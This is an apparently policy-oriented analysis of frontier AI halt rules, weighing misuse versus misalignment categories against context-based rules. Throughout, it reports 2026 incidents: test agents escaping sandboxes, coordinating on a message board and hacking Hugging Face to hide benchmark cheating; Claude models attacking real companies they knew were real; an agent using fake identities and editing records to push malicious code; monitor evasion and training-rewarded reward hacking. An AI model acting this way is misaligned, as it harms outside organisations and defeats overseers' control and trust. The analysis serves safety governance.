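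AISI's results were less reassuring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, carried out complete supply-chain attacks outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

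These findings can both be true because the situations were different, and a model may respect one kind of boundary more than another. AISI also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

Skill could also explain some of the difference, because a model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack. As an invented example, suppose an older model attempts a forbidden attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 15% of its attempts, so it completes an attack in 6% of runs. If its successor attempts one in only 35% of runs but succeeds in 80% of its attempts, it completes an attack in 28% of runs. The newer model is slightly less willing to attack but completes nearly five times as many attacks. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI found more unsanctioned attack activity in general from Astra than from previous OpenAI models.

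As the example shows, any developer that relies on alignment to contain a hacking model needs the model's behavior to improve at least as fast as its skill. Monitoring gives some protection if it doesn't, but OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, so it isn't evidence that the models would try to do so on their own.

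In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That assurance is hard to accept at face value because, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic had disclosed weeks earlier that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration left a testing environment connected to the internet.

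### Automated AI research as a second shared capability

The ability to do AI research is also useful to both people, such as thieves, and misaligned models. Google calls it a possible "cross-cutting risk factor" and treats it as a capability shared by misuse and misalignment, but puts cyber under misuse. OpenAI does the opposite. At the High level, it asks for safeguards against both misuse and misalignment in cyber, but only for security controls in AI research. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that OpenAI would also require misalignment safeguards for internal use of models at High in AI research. Each company accepts that at least one capability belongs to both kinds of risk, so neither can rely on premise 4 as a general rule.

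### The case for filing by main threat

A framework could still list each capability under its main threat for simplicity. Google bases its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and a good argument for this is that almost any general skill has some use to both a criminal and a misaligned model. Google puts manipulation under misuse, for example, but a manipulative model could also talk an employee into giving it access. If every secondary use counted, developers might have to apply every safeguard to every capable model. That would be expensive. OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

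A company that files cyber capabilities under misuse can still watch the model for other reasons. The classification would matter much less if every model with dangerous hacking capabilities also reached Google's misalignment threshold. That could well happen, but the framework doesn't guarantee it. Google can also accept a model at the misalignment threshold if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous propensities, and the contrasting results for Astra suggest how difficult that judgement can be.

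A more serious problem is that the main threat changes over a model's life. Before release, few hostile people can reach the model, so the main cyber danger during testing may be the model itself. After release, it may be criminals. Suppose criminals would cause 100 units of harm with a released model, and the model would cause 10 acting on its own during testing. Misuse is the main threat overall, so a category-based rule holds back the release but does not restrict testing. The 10 units of harm still occur, although better isolation of the test computers might have prevented most of that harm.

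Fixing this would add little text to a framework. OpenAI's guidelines for High do it in one extra line, and Google already has a heading for capabilities that cut across both kinds of risk. But moving cyber to that heading would change Google's rules only for high-risk internal deployment, because Google doesn't make deployment mitigations a condition of further development under either heading. If Google had developed Astra, its acceptance rules would have let training and testing continue without the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI required, as long as the weights were secure enough.

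## The 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems while the companies or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack. Because this harm happened during tests, the argument for restricting tests as well as releases is more than theoretical. If the categories of misuse and misalignment are useful for choosing a halt, they should show what kind of harm this was and what the developers ought to have stopped.

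### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on its own computers. In each task, a model must break into flawed software and retrieve a secret piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. All of them had reduced refusals for hacking, and OpenAI had left off the filters that guard its products, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The unreleased model, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

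OpenAI ran the models as agents, separate copies that each use software tools to work through a task. It had given the agents no internet access and intended to keep them separate from one another. But by July 8 some of them were leaving messages for one another on a shared board, and over the next few days they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

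Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its side, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not learn that the agents were its own until July 20, a day after a security alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this late discovery among the main revelations of the company's report. OpenAI had an earlier chance to find out. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They closed the routes they had found, and the tests resumed.

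OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research works on controlling models that may be untrustworthy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers made up more than half of the agents on the board but only a few percent of the total.

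METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents already had a way to produce correct flags, which Greenblatt says took them less than four hours to develop. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained each flag, and they were trying to make their cheating look like honest work. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

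OpenAI first said, in July, that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. In August it still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but it also described the agents' worry about the scorer. The two explanations overlap a good deal, and in both the agents were trying to do well on a test.

Many agents recognised that attacking a real company went beyond their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then noted that it would serve the goal. Another stopped over the same concern but resumed when a different agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agent that resumed after "GO" makes it hard to call the whole incident misalignment, because it acted on a harmful instruction, much as a model does in misuse. But the instruction came from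 another agent, so there was no person to ban or prosecute.

OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own missing safeguards. It found that the prototype had cheated more and more during a training run, and that training had rewarded the cheating. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. On the safeguards, OpenAI found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

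Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its claim that monitoring would have stopped the attack. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood could examine and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their review. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, although they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The figures for agents and messages are therefore better supported than the claim about monitoring.

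### The tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. The review found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests came from Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills for several developers. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and should find a hidden flag. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

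Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs where this happened, the model recognised that the company was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and it used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

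These models all had their usual safety training, and none was a reduced-refusal version, but they lacked the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released models. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

The first review missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

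Meta had a similar incident but has said much less about it. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model then exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Irregular told NPR (2026) that this was the same kind of incident as Anthropic's. Meta would not tell NPR what its model had done after it got out of the test environment.

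### The British institute's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave the models in its tests internet access so that they could download tools. The institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs, with the developers' cyber filters switched off.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

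Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, or 3%. Those rates are probably misleading because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

AISI thinks the task's difficulty contributed. An error in some runs made it look as if the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also never told the models to stay off the open internet or leave real people alone. It admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

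### Four questions about the company cases

The premises behind the split between misuse and misalignment suggest asking, in each case, whether a hostile person was using the model, whether the company had released that version, and whether the model went beyond its instructions. A further question is whether the company's own framework would have required a halt.

| Case | Was there a hostile user? | Had the company released that version? | Did the model exceed its instructions? | Did the framework then in force require a halt? |
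|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | No | Yes | Not clearly |
| Anthropic, four incidents | No | No | Partly | No |
| Meta | None reported | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |

The first two answers exclude ordinary misuse. The staff who set up these tests wanted the models to attack only simulated targets. Holding back a release would not have prevented any of the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents, because the models were being tested in versions the public could not use. Transformer noted that even the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the Hugging Face attack lacked its guardrails.

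The third question is harder. OpenAI's agents had a task that concerned particular pieces of software, and they often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Anthropic had told Claude to find a flag without saying which systems it could search. Taken literally, those instructions arguably allowed Claude to attack any system it could reach, though Anthropic clearly did not want that. All of these cases still count as misalignment, even where the instructions were poor, because no developer intended the attacks or would have allowed them.

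A break-in on the scale of the Hugging Face attack would not by itself trigger a halt under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework's thresholds are levels of ability, so an incident matters only as evidence of what a model can do. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for a model at the Critical level.

OpenAI did not announce that the prototype had reached Critical. It could have argued that the prototype had, because the agents did something like the novel attack on hardened targets in its definition of Critical. But the attack took hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries, and whether the targets counted as hardened is debatable. In July, OpenAI promised to take the completed review to the internal bodies that oversee the framework.

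It is unclear whether OpenAI's guideline on large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity also applies. The tests involved tens of thousands of agents, which is large-scale, but a test isn't quite "use" in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap. It focused on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, which OpenAI considered the riskiest work, and did not cover the ExploitGym tests in the same way.

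OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control and has a lower bar for harm, but no reported consequence of these incidents came close to meeting even that bar.

Anthropic's commitments to delay depended on a model crossing its threshold for automated AI research, and nothing in its accounts suggests that these models had done so. Axios points out that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, but withdrew this commitment in February. The earlier commitment might have applied, at least to Mythos 5, although Anthropic could have replied that isolating the tests properly would restore control.

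Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, argued that the Hugging Face attack would seemingly not count as a reportable incident under any of the three American state laws on frontier AI.

### Faulty tests and faulty models

An open connection explains how a model was able to reach a real company, but not why the model attacked it. Anthropic and Meta could still reasonably blame much of what happened on an open connection, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), however, told Meta that misconfigurations are "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

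Anthropic changed its view as it investigated. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to the models' recklessness and partly to their biased reasoning, a tendency to read evidence in whatever way lets them continue the task.

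The change came largely from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident and altered the evidence it saw. If the faulty set-up was the whole problem, better information should have stopped the attacks. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised it. But Mythos 5 continued to take harmful actions after Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

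In most reruns using the same method, the research model continued the attack. Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop in the original run as a hopeful sign, but that outcome may have been luck.

Fixing either the test setup or the model reduces the number of attacks, and fixing both reduces it most. In a hypothetical case, a company runs 100,000 hacking tests and mistakenly leaves 100 of them connected to the internet. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, about 30%. At those rates, Mythos 5 would attack real systems in about 80 tests and Mythos 5.1 in about 30. Disconnecting half of the 100 exposed tests would reduce those numbers to about 40 and 15.

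Now suppose the model can also open a connection for itself in 1% of the sealed tests. That adds about 1,000 connected tests and brings the number of attacks by the first model to about 880. Correcting the original mistake would then prevent only 80 of them. The important difference between the OpenAI case and those at Irregular is that OpenAI had sealed its tests and checked the seal, but the models got out anyway. OpenAI could call this a security failure too, since its sandbox had flaws, as any complex software does. But the models had to find those flaws, and a company can't list in advance all the flaws that a better hacker might discover.

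The behaviour may begin in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments that models had exploited, or could exploit, for undeserved rewards. The resulting model tended to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack simulated companies, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. This fits OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded its prototype for cheating, although Anthropic cautions that cheating in training is not the only cause. If this explanation is broadly right, better sandboxes will contain the tendency but not remove it.

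### What the companies stopped

Both companies stopped a good deal of work after these incidents, even though their frameworks did not clearly require it.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Use of its most advanced models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each kind of work had suitable controls |
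| OpenAI, by August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, by August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI, after September 20 | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from July 23 | Hacking tests, both its own and those run by outside partners | Briefly for its own; longer for partners' tests of unreleased models |
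| Anthropic, by August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |

OpenAI's first pause is the clearest evidence of how the companies chose what to pause. It applied to runs that could execute code or reach the internet, whatever the research was for. It did not apply to runs that could do neither, even if they used the same model. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

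Anthropic took a similar approach. Its new rules for outside testers require a sealed environment by default, a check that each task is solvable, and monitoring that can end a test. Testers must also tell the model what it may not do, such as access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The rules apply to partners who run hacking tests in their own environments on models with reduced safeguards, not to customers who use a guarded model such as Claude Fable 5.

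The two-week pause at OpenAI fits this pattern less well, because the company defined it by the training method and by its plans to release the models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its new safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The company was also responding to its separate finding about Astra's hacking ability. But it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them in drills and extend its monitoring, which all concern what a model can reach and who would notice. It restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

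OpenAI restricted one model itself, the prototype. It deactivated the prototype, encrypted its weights and ended researchers' access to it. This came closest to a halt based on misalignment, because the prototype's behavior had shown what it would do. It was probably also the easiest decision, because no product depended on the model.

The September pause also followed a failure of access control. IT之家 reports that on September 20 a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The incident appears to have been much smaller than July's, but this pause covered more of the company's work. OpenAI later said that its environments for training frontier models would have no live internet connection, as part of a wider policy for each stage of a model's life.

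AISI, which doesn't develop models, stopped its tests within an hour of the first alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models. This was an outside tester stopping the activity that had gone wrong, not a deployment or development halt in the usual sense.

The companies' response was consistent with the category-based rule, since the models were misaligned and the developers limited work inside the company. But the rule doesn't help developers decide which work to limit, and it would have led them to look for the danger in the wrong place. The models did the damage during tests in which OpenAI and AISI switched off safeguards and set hard hacking tasks, largely to learn how much the models could help an attacker. A strict division would class those tests as precautions against misuse.

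A developer needs such tests to learn whether a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards to build, so a long halt to testing, unlike a halt to sales, would leave it less able to judge the model it was worried about. Anthropic therefore resumed its own hacking tests once it had a monitor that could block an attempted escape in real time, and resumed its partners' tests under the new rules. By August 31 most of its reinforcement learning was running again too, though staff had yet to review some high-risk environments by hand.

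## Whether a halt should depend on where the model is used

OpenAI's first pause after the Hugging Face attack applied to runs that could execute code or reach the internet, whatever the research was for. A context-based rule extends that approach to every stage of a model's development and use. For each activity, the developer asks who has access to the model and what it can reach.

The people with access to a model might be five researchers, the whole staff, a dozen approved customers or the general public. The model's affordances are the things it can reach, such as a coding tool, the internet, a payroll system or the training of the next model. Millions of people can use a chatbot with no tools, but it can reach almost nothing. Only a few researchers may use an agent that rewrites a company's training code, yet that agent can alter every later model. If the developer can't justify a combination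 of users and affordances, it removes some of the users or some of the connections, without first having to decide whether the danger counts as misuse or misalignment.

### Rules that already depend on context

Anthropic's policy lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Of these, the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings depends most on usage. Two companies could run identical models, and only the one that relied heavily on its model and gave it sensitive access would be over the threshold.

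Some of Anthropic's reporting duties also depend on use. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. The report covers an internal model only if the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. Any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using a model with significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

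This is a duty to report, not a halt provision. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, so the model may have been doing research for a month or more before the public hears about it. The duty still depends partly on the category of risk, because an internal model that was unusually good at designing weapons, but no better than its predecessors at research or sabotage, would not trigger it.

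OpenAI relies on context more thoroughly in the scheme it published on November 18, 2026, which has three stages:

- **Research.** OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. IT之家 reports several layers of isolation: sandboxes with few permissions, virtual machines (software imitations of a separate computer), and boundaries around networks and cloud accounts.
- **Internal deployment.** Staff connect the model to more systems, so isolation can do less. OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, on protections built into the surrounding system, and on real-time monitoring. It looks especially for attempts to get around security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.
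- **External deployment.** OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

OpenAI now demands stronger evidence throughout training that a model's behaviour is aligned, and it accepts that this slows releases. It also concedes that the Hugging Face attack showed it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone. This matters because the research stage would otherwise look like the safest of the three.

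The scheme still keeps a little of the category-based rule. OpenAI mentions misuse only in its heading for external deployment, while its headings for the two earlier stages concern containment, alignment and monitoring. Monitoring may well catch a rogue employee too, but the headings suggest that OpenAI was thinking of risks from the model itself at those stages.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in 2025, counts a model as deployed only when its developer makes it available to a third party. It separately requires large developers to describe risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to explain how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53, so it probably leaves similar gaps.

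Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code goes further in its wording, since signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and it is debatable how far it covers a model that a company only ever uses internally.

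In its Frontier Governance Framework, its compliance document for California and the EU, OpenAI says that a model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed" until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. The framework implies that such a model may not be developed further or used internally either, but it spells out only the withholding of deployment, which leaves OpenAI considerable discretion.

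A court may still have to consider harm that a model causes before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If OpenAI is found liable for what its models did during tests, the narrow legal definition of deployment will matter less.

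### Why context is a useful guide

A developer can't use a capability test alone to estimate how much harm to expect from a model, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and what it is connected to. The same weights can be nearly harmless on an isolated machine and very dangerous with an administrator's password to a hospital network. A failure rate that is tolerable when a few thousand staff use the model can be intolerable when the public uses it.

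Developers also know more about context than about motives. A company about to start using a model doesn't know which employee might turn against it, which customer is a criminal or whether the model has a hidden aim. But the company issues the accounts and sets up the network, so it can list who has access and what the model can reach. If it can't produce that list, that is a problem it can fix.

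The list may be wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for days before the company knew. A company's records are less reliable when a model can open its own connections, and the hacking models for which those records matter most are also the most likely to do this. Developers therefore need to test their controls instead of assuming they work.

Outsiders can help with that more easily than they can judge a model's goals. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to internal models and systems. Depending on the evaluation, this can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of a model. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such arrangements give evaluators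 less access than employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator with moderate access could still check whether a training cluster is connected to the internet.

The strongest practical argument for using context is that it allows narrow halts. Suppose a company is running 1,000 jobs with a new model. Of these, 900 have no network access, 80 can reach the company's internal network and 20 can reach the internet. A full development halt would stop all 1,000. If the 100 connected jobs account for 90% of the danger, halting only those would remove that danger and let the other 900 continue.

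Companies will probably also be quicker to call a narrow halt, because it costs them less. A manager who must choose between stopping everything and stopping nothing has a strong incentive to decide that the warning signs are ambiguous. But a company could also use a narrow halt as an excuse, by stopping the 100 jobs, announcing that it had acted, and never checking whether the other 900 were safe.

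### Five objections to relying on context alone

A model's context changes if it is stolen. A model that ten researchers use on a sealed machine may, after a theft, be available to a foreign intelligence service that can connect it to anything, possibly for months before an open equivalent exists. Defenders of the rule can reply that people who could plausibly steal the weights should count among those who can reach the model. That is reasonable, but the developer would then have to guess which attackers want the model and how capable they are, which makes motives relevant again.

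Knowing where a model is used helps a developer decide where to intervene, but not which safeguard to use. Checking customers may keep a criminal away from a hacking model, for example, but it won't stop the model from going beyond its instructions. So the distinction between misuse and misalignment is still useful for choosing safeguards, even if it is a poor way to decide on halts.

Companies can also define words such as "deployment" to leave out risky work. SB 53's definition excludes a company's own use, and even a rule that covered internal use might not cover tests such as OpenAI's ExploitGym runs. The best response is to write the rule without such words. For example, a rule that no run may hold a password to an outside system without approval would apply whether the company called the run a test, an experiment or a product.

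The objection that a rule about use may never halt training is harder to answer. The rule can cover reinforcement learning, because a model may run code and use tools during it. OpenAI's September incident, for example, happened during training. But the rule barely applies to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, because the model doesn't yet act on anything. A developer that considers only the present context therefore has almost no reason to halt at that stage.

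The reasons to stop pretraining mostly concern what happens after the run is finished, when thieves can take the weights and the company's own staff will want to use the model. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September for reinforcement learning runs wouldn't cover pretraining.

Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next frontier model, though not because of any rule of this kind. It moved the start from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the weights and improve alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security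 incident had prompted the delay.

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern what the model might do, or what someone might do with it, once it is finished, rather than what it can reach during pretraining. A context-based rule can account for this by requiring the developer to show, before training begins, that it will be able to protect and control the finished model. The rule then has to rely on forecasts about a model that doesn't exist yet, which are much less certain than a list of current network connections.

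Finally, contexts change faster than companies can review them. An employee can connect a model to a new database in minutes, while Anthropic's Risk Reports appear three to six months apart. If 500 employees each added one tool a month, there would be 1,500 to 3,000 changes between reports.

Nobody could review all of those changes individually, but a company can technically block a model from using a new connection in a sensitive category until someone approves it. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. If OpenAI set automatic alarms for those conditions, the relevant changes could reopen a review at once. The company has already made it easier to intervene quickly by building its Control Room into the system that produces the models' outputs, so a stop command works even if a research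 team hasn't built its own off switch.

### A rule that combines context and the source of harm

A combined rule can keep the advantages of basing a halt on where the model is used, while matching safeguards to who or what might cause the harm. At every stage, the developer considers outside users, insiders, thieves and the model itself as possible sources of harm. For each source, it needs an adequate argument that severe harm is unlikely. If an argument is missing or too weak, the developer stops the narrowest activity that depends on it. If that would not be enough, it stops a wider one, which can include training.

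Ideally, the arguments would be safety cases, which OpenAI describes as comprehensive, structured and evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats them as an aspiration because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear engineering.

A hypothetical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. Its alignment is uncertain because it left its permitted scope in two of 1,000 trials and may have detected that some of the others were tests. The developer protects the weights at SL3, which should stop criminal gangs but not a leading intelligence agency. The developer's filters block most forbidden hacking requests, but no outsider has tested them yet.

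The three rules have different results at five stages of this model's life:

| Stage | Category-based rule | Context-based rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Continue if cyber counts as misuse; halt or limit if it counts as misalignment | Continue in sealed environments; halt runs with network access | The same, and halt work on any server where a state could probably steal the weights |
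| Coding by staff | Continue if misuse; halt or limit if misalignment | Continue without access to security systems | The same, with logs of all use and hacking functions only for staff who need them |
| Automated AI research | Continue if misuse; halt or limit if misalignment | Halt direct access to the next model's training | The same, and let no employee direct the research agents alone |
| Release to 50 security firms | Release with safeguards if misuse; no separate condition if misalignment | Release for work on the firms' own systems | The same, with a monitor that can block actions outside the agreed scope |
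| Public release | Hold until misuse safeguards are adequate; no separate condition if misalignment | Release without hacking functions or broad network access | The same, after outsiders have tested the filters and the developer has estimated rare failures at public scale |

Under the category-based rule, what a developer must halt depends almost entirely on how it classifies the failure. A developer that classifies hacking as misuse can continue all its internal work, including research in which the model helps to train its successor, while one that classifies it as misalignment has to halt or limit that work. The two failures in 1,000 trials don't settle which classification is right. The entries with no separate condition on release follow from premise 3, that release adds little to the danger of a misaligned model. Even so, few developers would want to sell a model that they had stopped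 using themselves.

The context-based and combined rules differ most during training. Few people have access to the model then, and it has access to little itself, so a developer that considers only authorised access would continue. Under the combined rule, the developer also has to consider theft, and SL3 isn't designed to stop the intelligence agencies that would be most interested in a hacking model. The narrowest remedy is to move the weights to isolated servers. If the developer has no servers that are secure enough, it has to pause the run, even if it has no worries about alignment and no plans to release the model.

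In automated research, a context-based rule already identifies the most important danger, that the model could alter its successor. The developer can still let the model suggest experiments and have people review every change to the training code. The combined rule adds protection against an employee who uses the research agents to give the next model a hidden loyalty. A developer that looked only at how many people could use the agents might overlook this misuse.

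Both rules allow the 50 firms in the limited release to use the model, but the firms' honesty doesn't make the model reliable. At a rate of two failures per 1,000 trials, a firm that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks could expect about 20 actions outside the agreed scope, and 50 such firms could expect about 1,000 in total. Most of these might be trivial, but one could involve an attack on another company.

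The combined rule requires a lot of work, because with four sources of harm and five stages, a developer has to produce 20 arguments for each model. Some would take a sentence, such as the argument that outside users can't misuse a model in training because they have no accounts, but others could take months. Anthropic notes in its policy that a single analysis may cover a broad category of models, and that small developers should be spared unnecessary work.

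A rule that stops the narrowest activity can also miss dangers that arise from several activities together. A message board may be harmless while agents have no internet access, and internet access may be manageable if the agents can't coordinate. A developer could have an adequate safety argument for each, but the combination helped OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. The developer therefore needs at least one safety argument that covers the whole stage, and should stop more than the newest activity if it can't tell which connection caused a problem.

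### Anthropic's row for automated research

Anthropic comes closest to the combined rule in its table's row on automated AI research, where it recommends an argument that covers all four sources of harm.

Anthropic's row differs from the combined rule mainly in how it connects the argument to a halt. Its argument applies once a model crosses the threshold, rather than separately at each stage. If the part about insiders failed, for example, Anthropic couldn't tell from the row whether to stop training, restrict one internal tool or delay a release. Where Anthropic's binding commitments apply, they call for delays to development and deployment "as needed", so the company can choose a narrow or broad halt.

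The row also deals with a problem that any version of the combined rule would face: AI systems may by then be doing much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment. Anthropic warns that a capable model could manipulate the evidence, so arguments about the model's own behaviour should meet very high standards. In the hypothetical case, the developer shouldn't let the model analyse its own two failures unless people or other systems carefully check the analysis.

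The other problem is the cost of security, which Anthropic would calibrate to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. Developers within such a regime wouldn't need to protect their weights from one another. Agreement among companies or governments could therefore make the argument about thieves easier to support and some halts unnecessary.

Anthropic's row and the combined rule both depend heavily on who decides whether an argument is adequate. Anthropic admits that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally judge the arguments. OpenAI judges its own safeguards. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

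thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify one that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy, which he takes as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another in earnest. The combined rule doesn't solve this. It has an advantage where an argument concerns access, because an outsider can test a claim that a cluster is isolated. An argument that a model has no wish to escape is much harder to check.

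### Limits on capability itself

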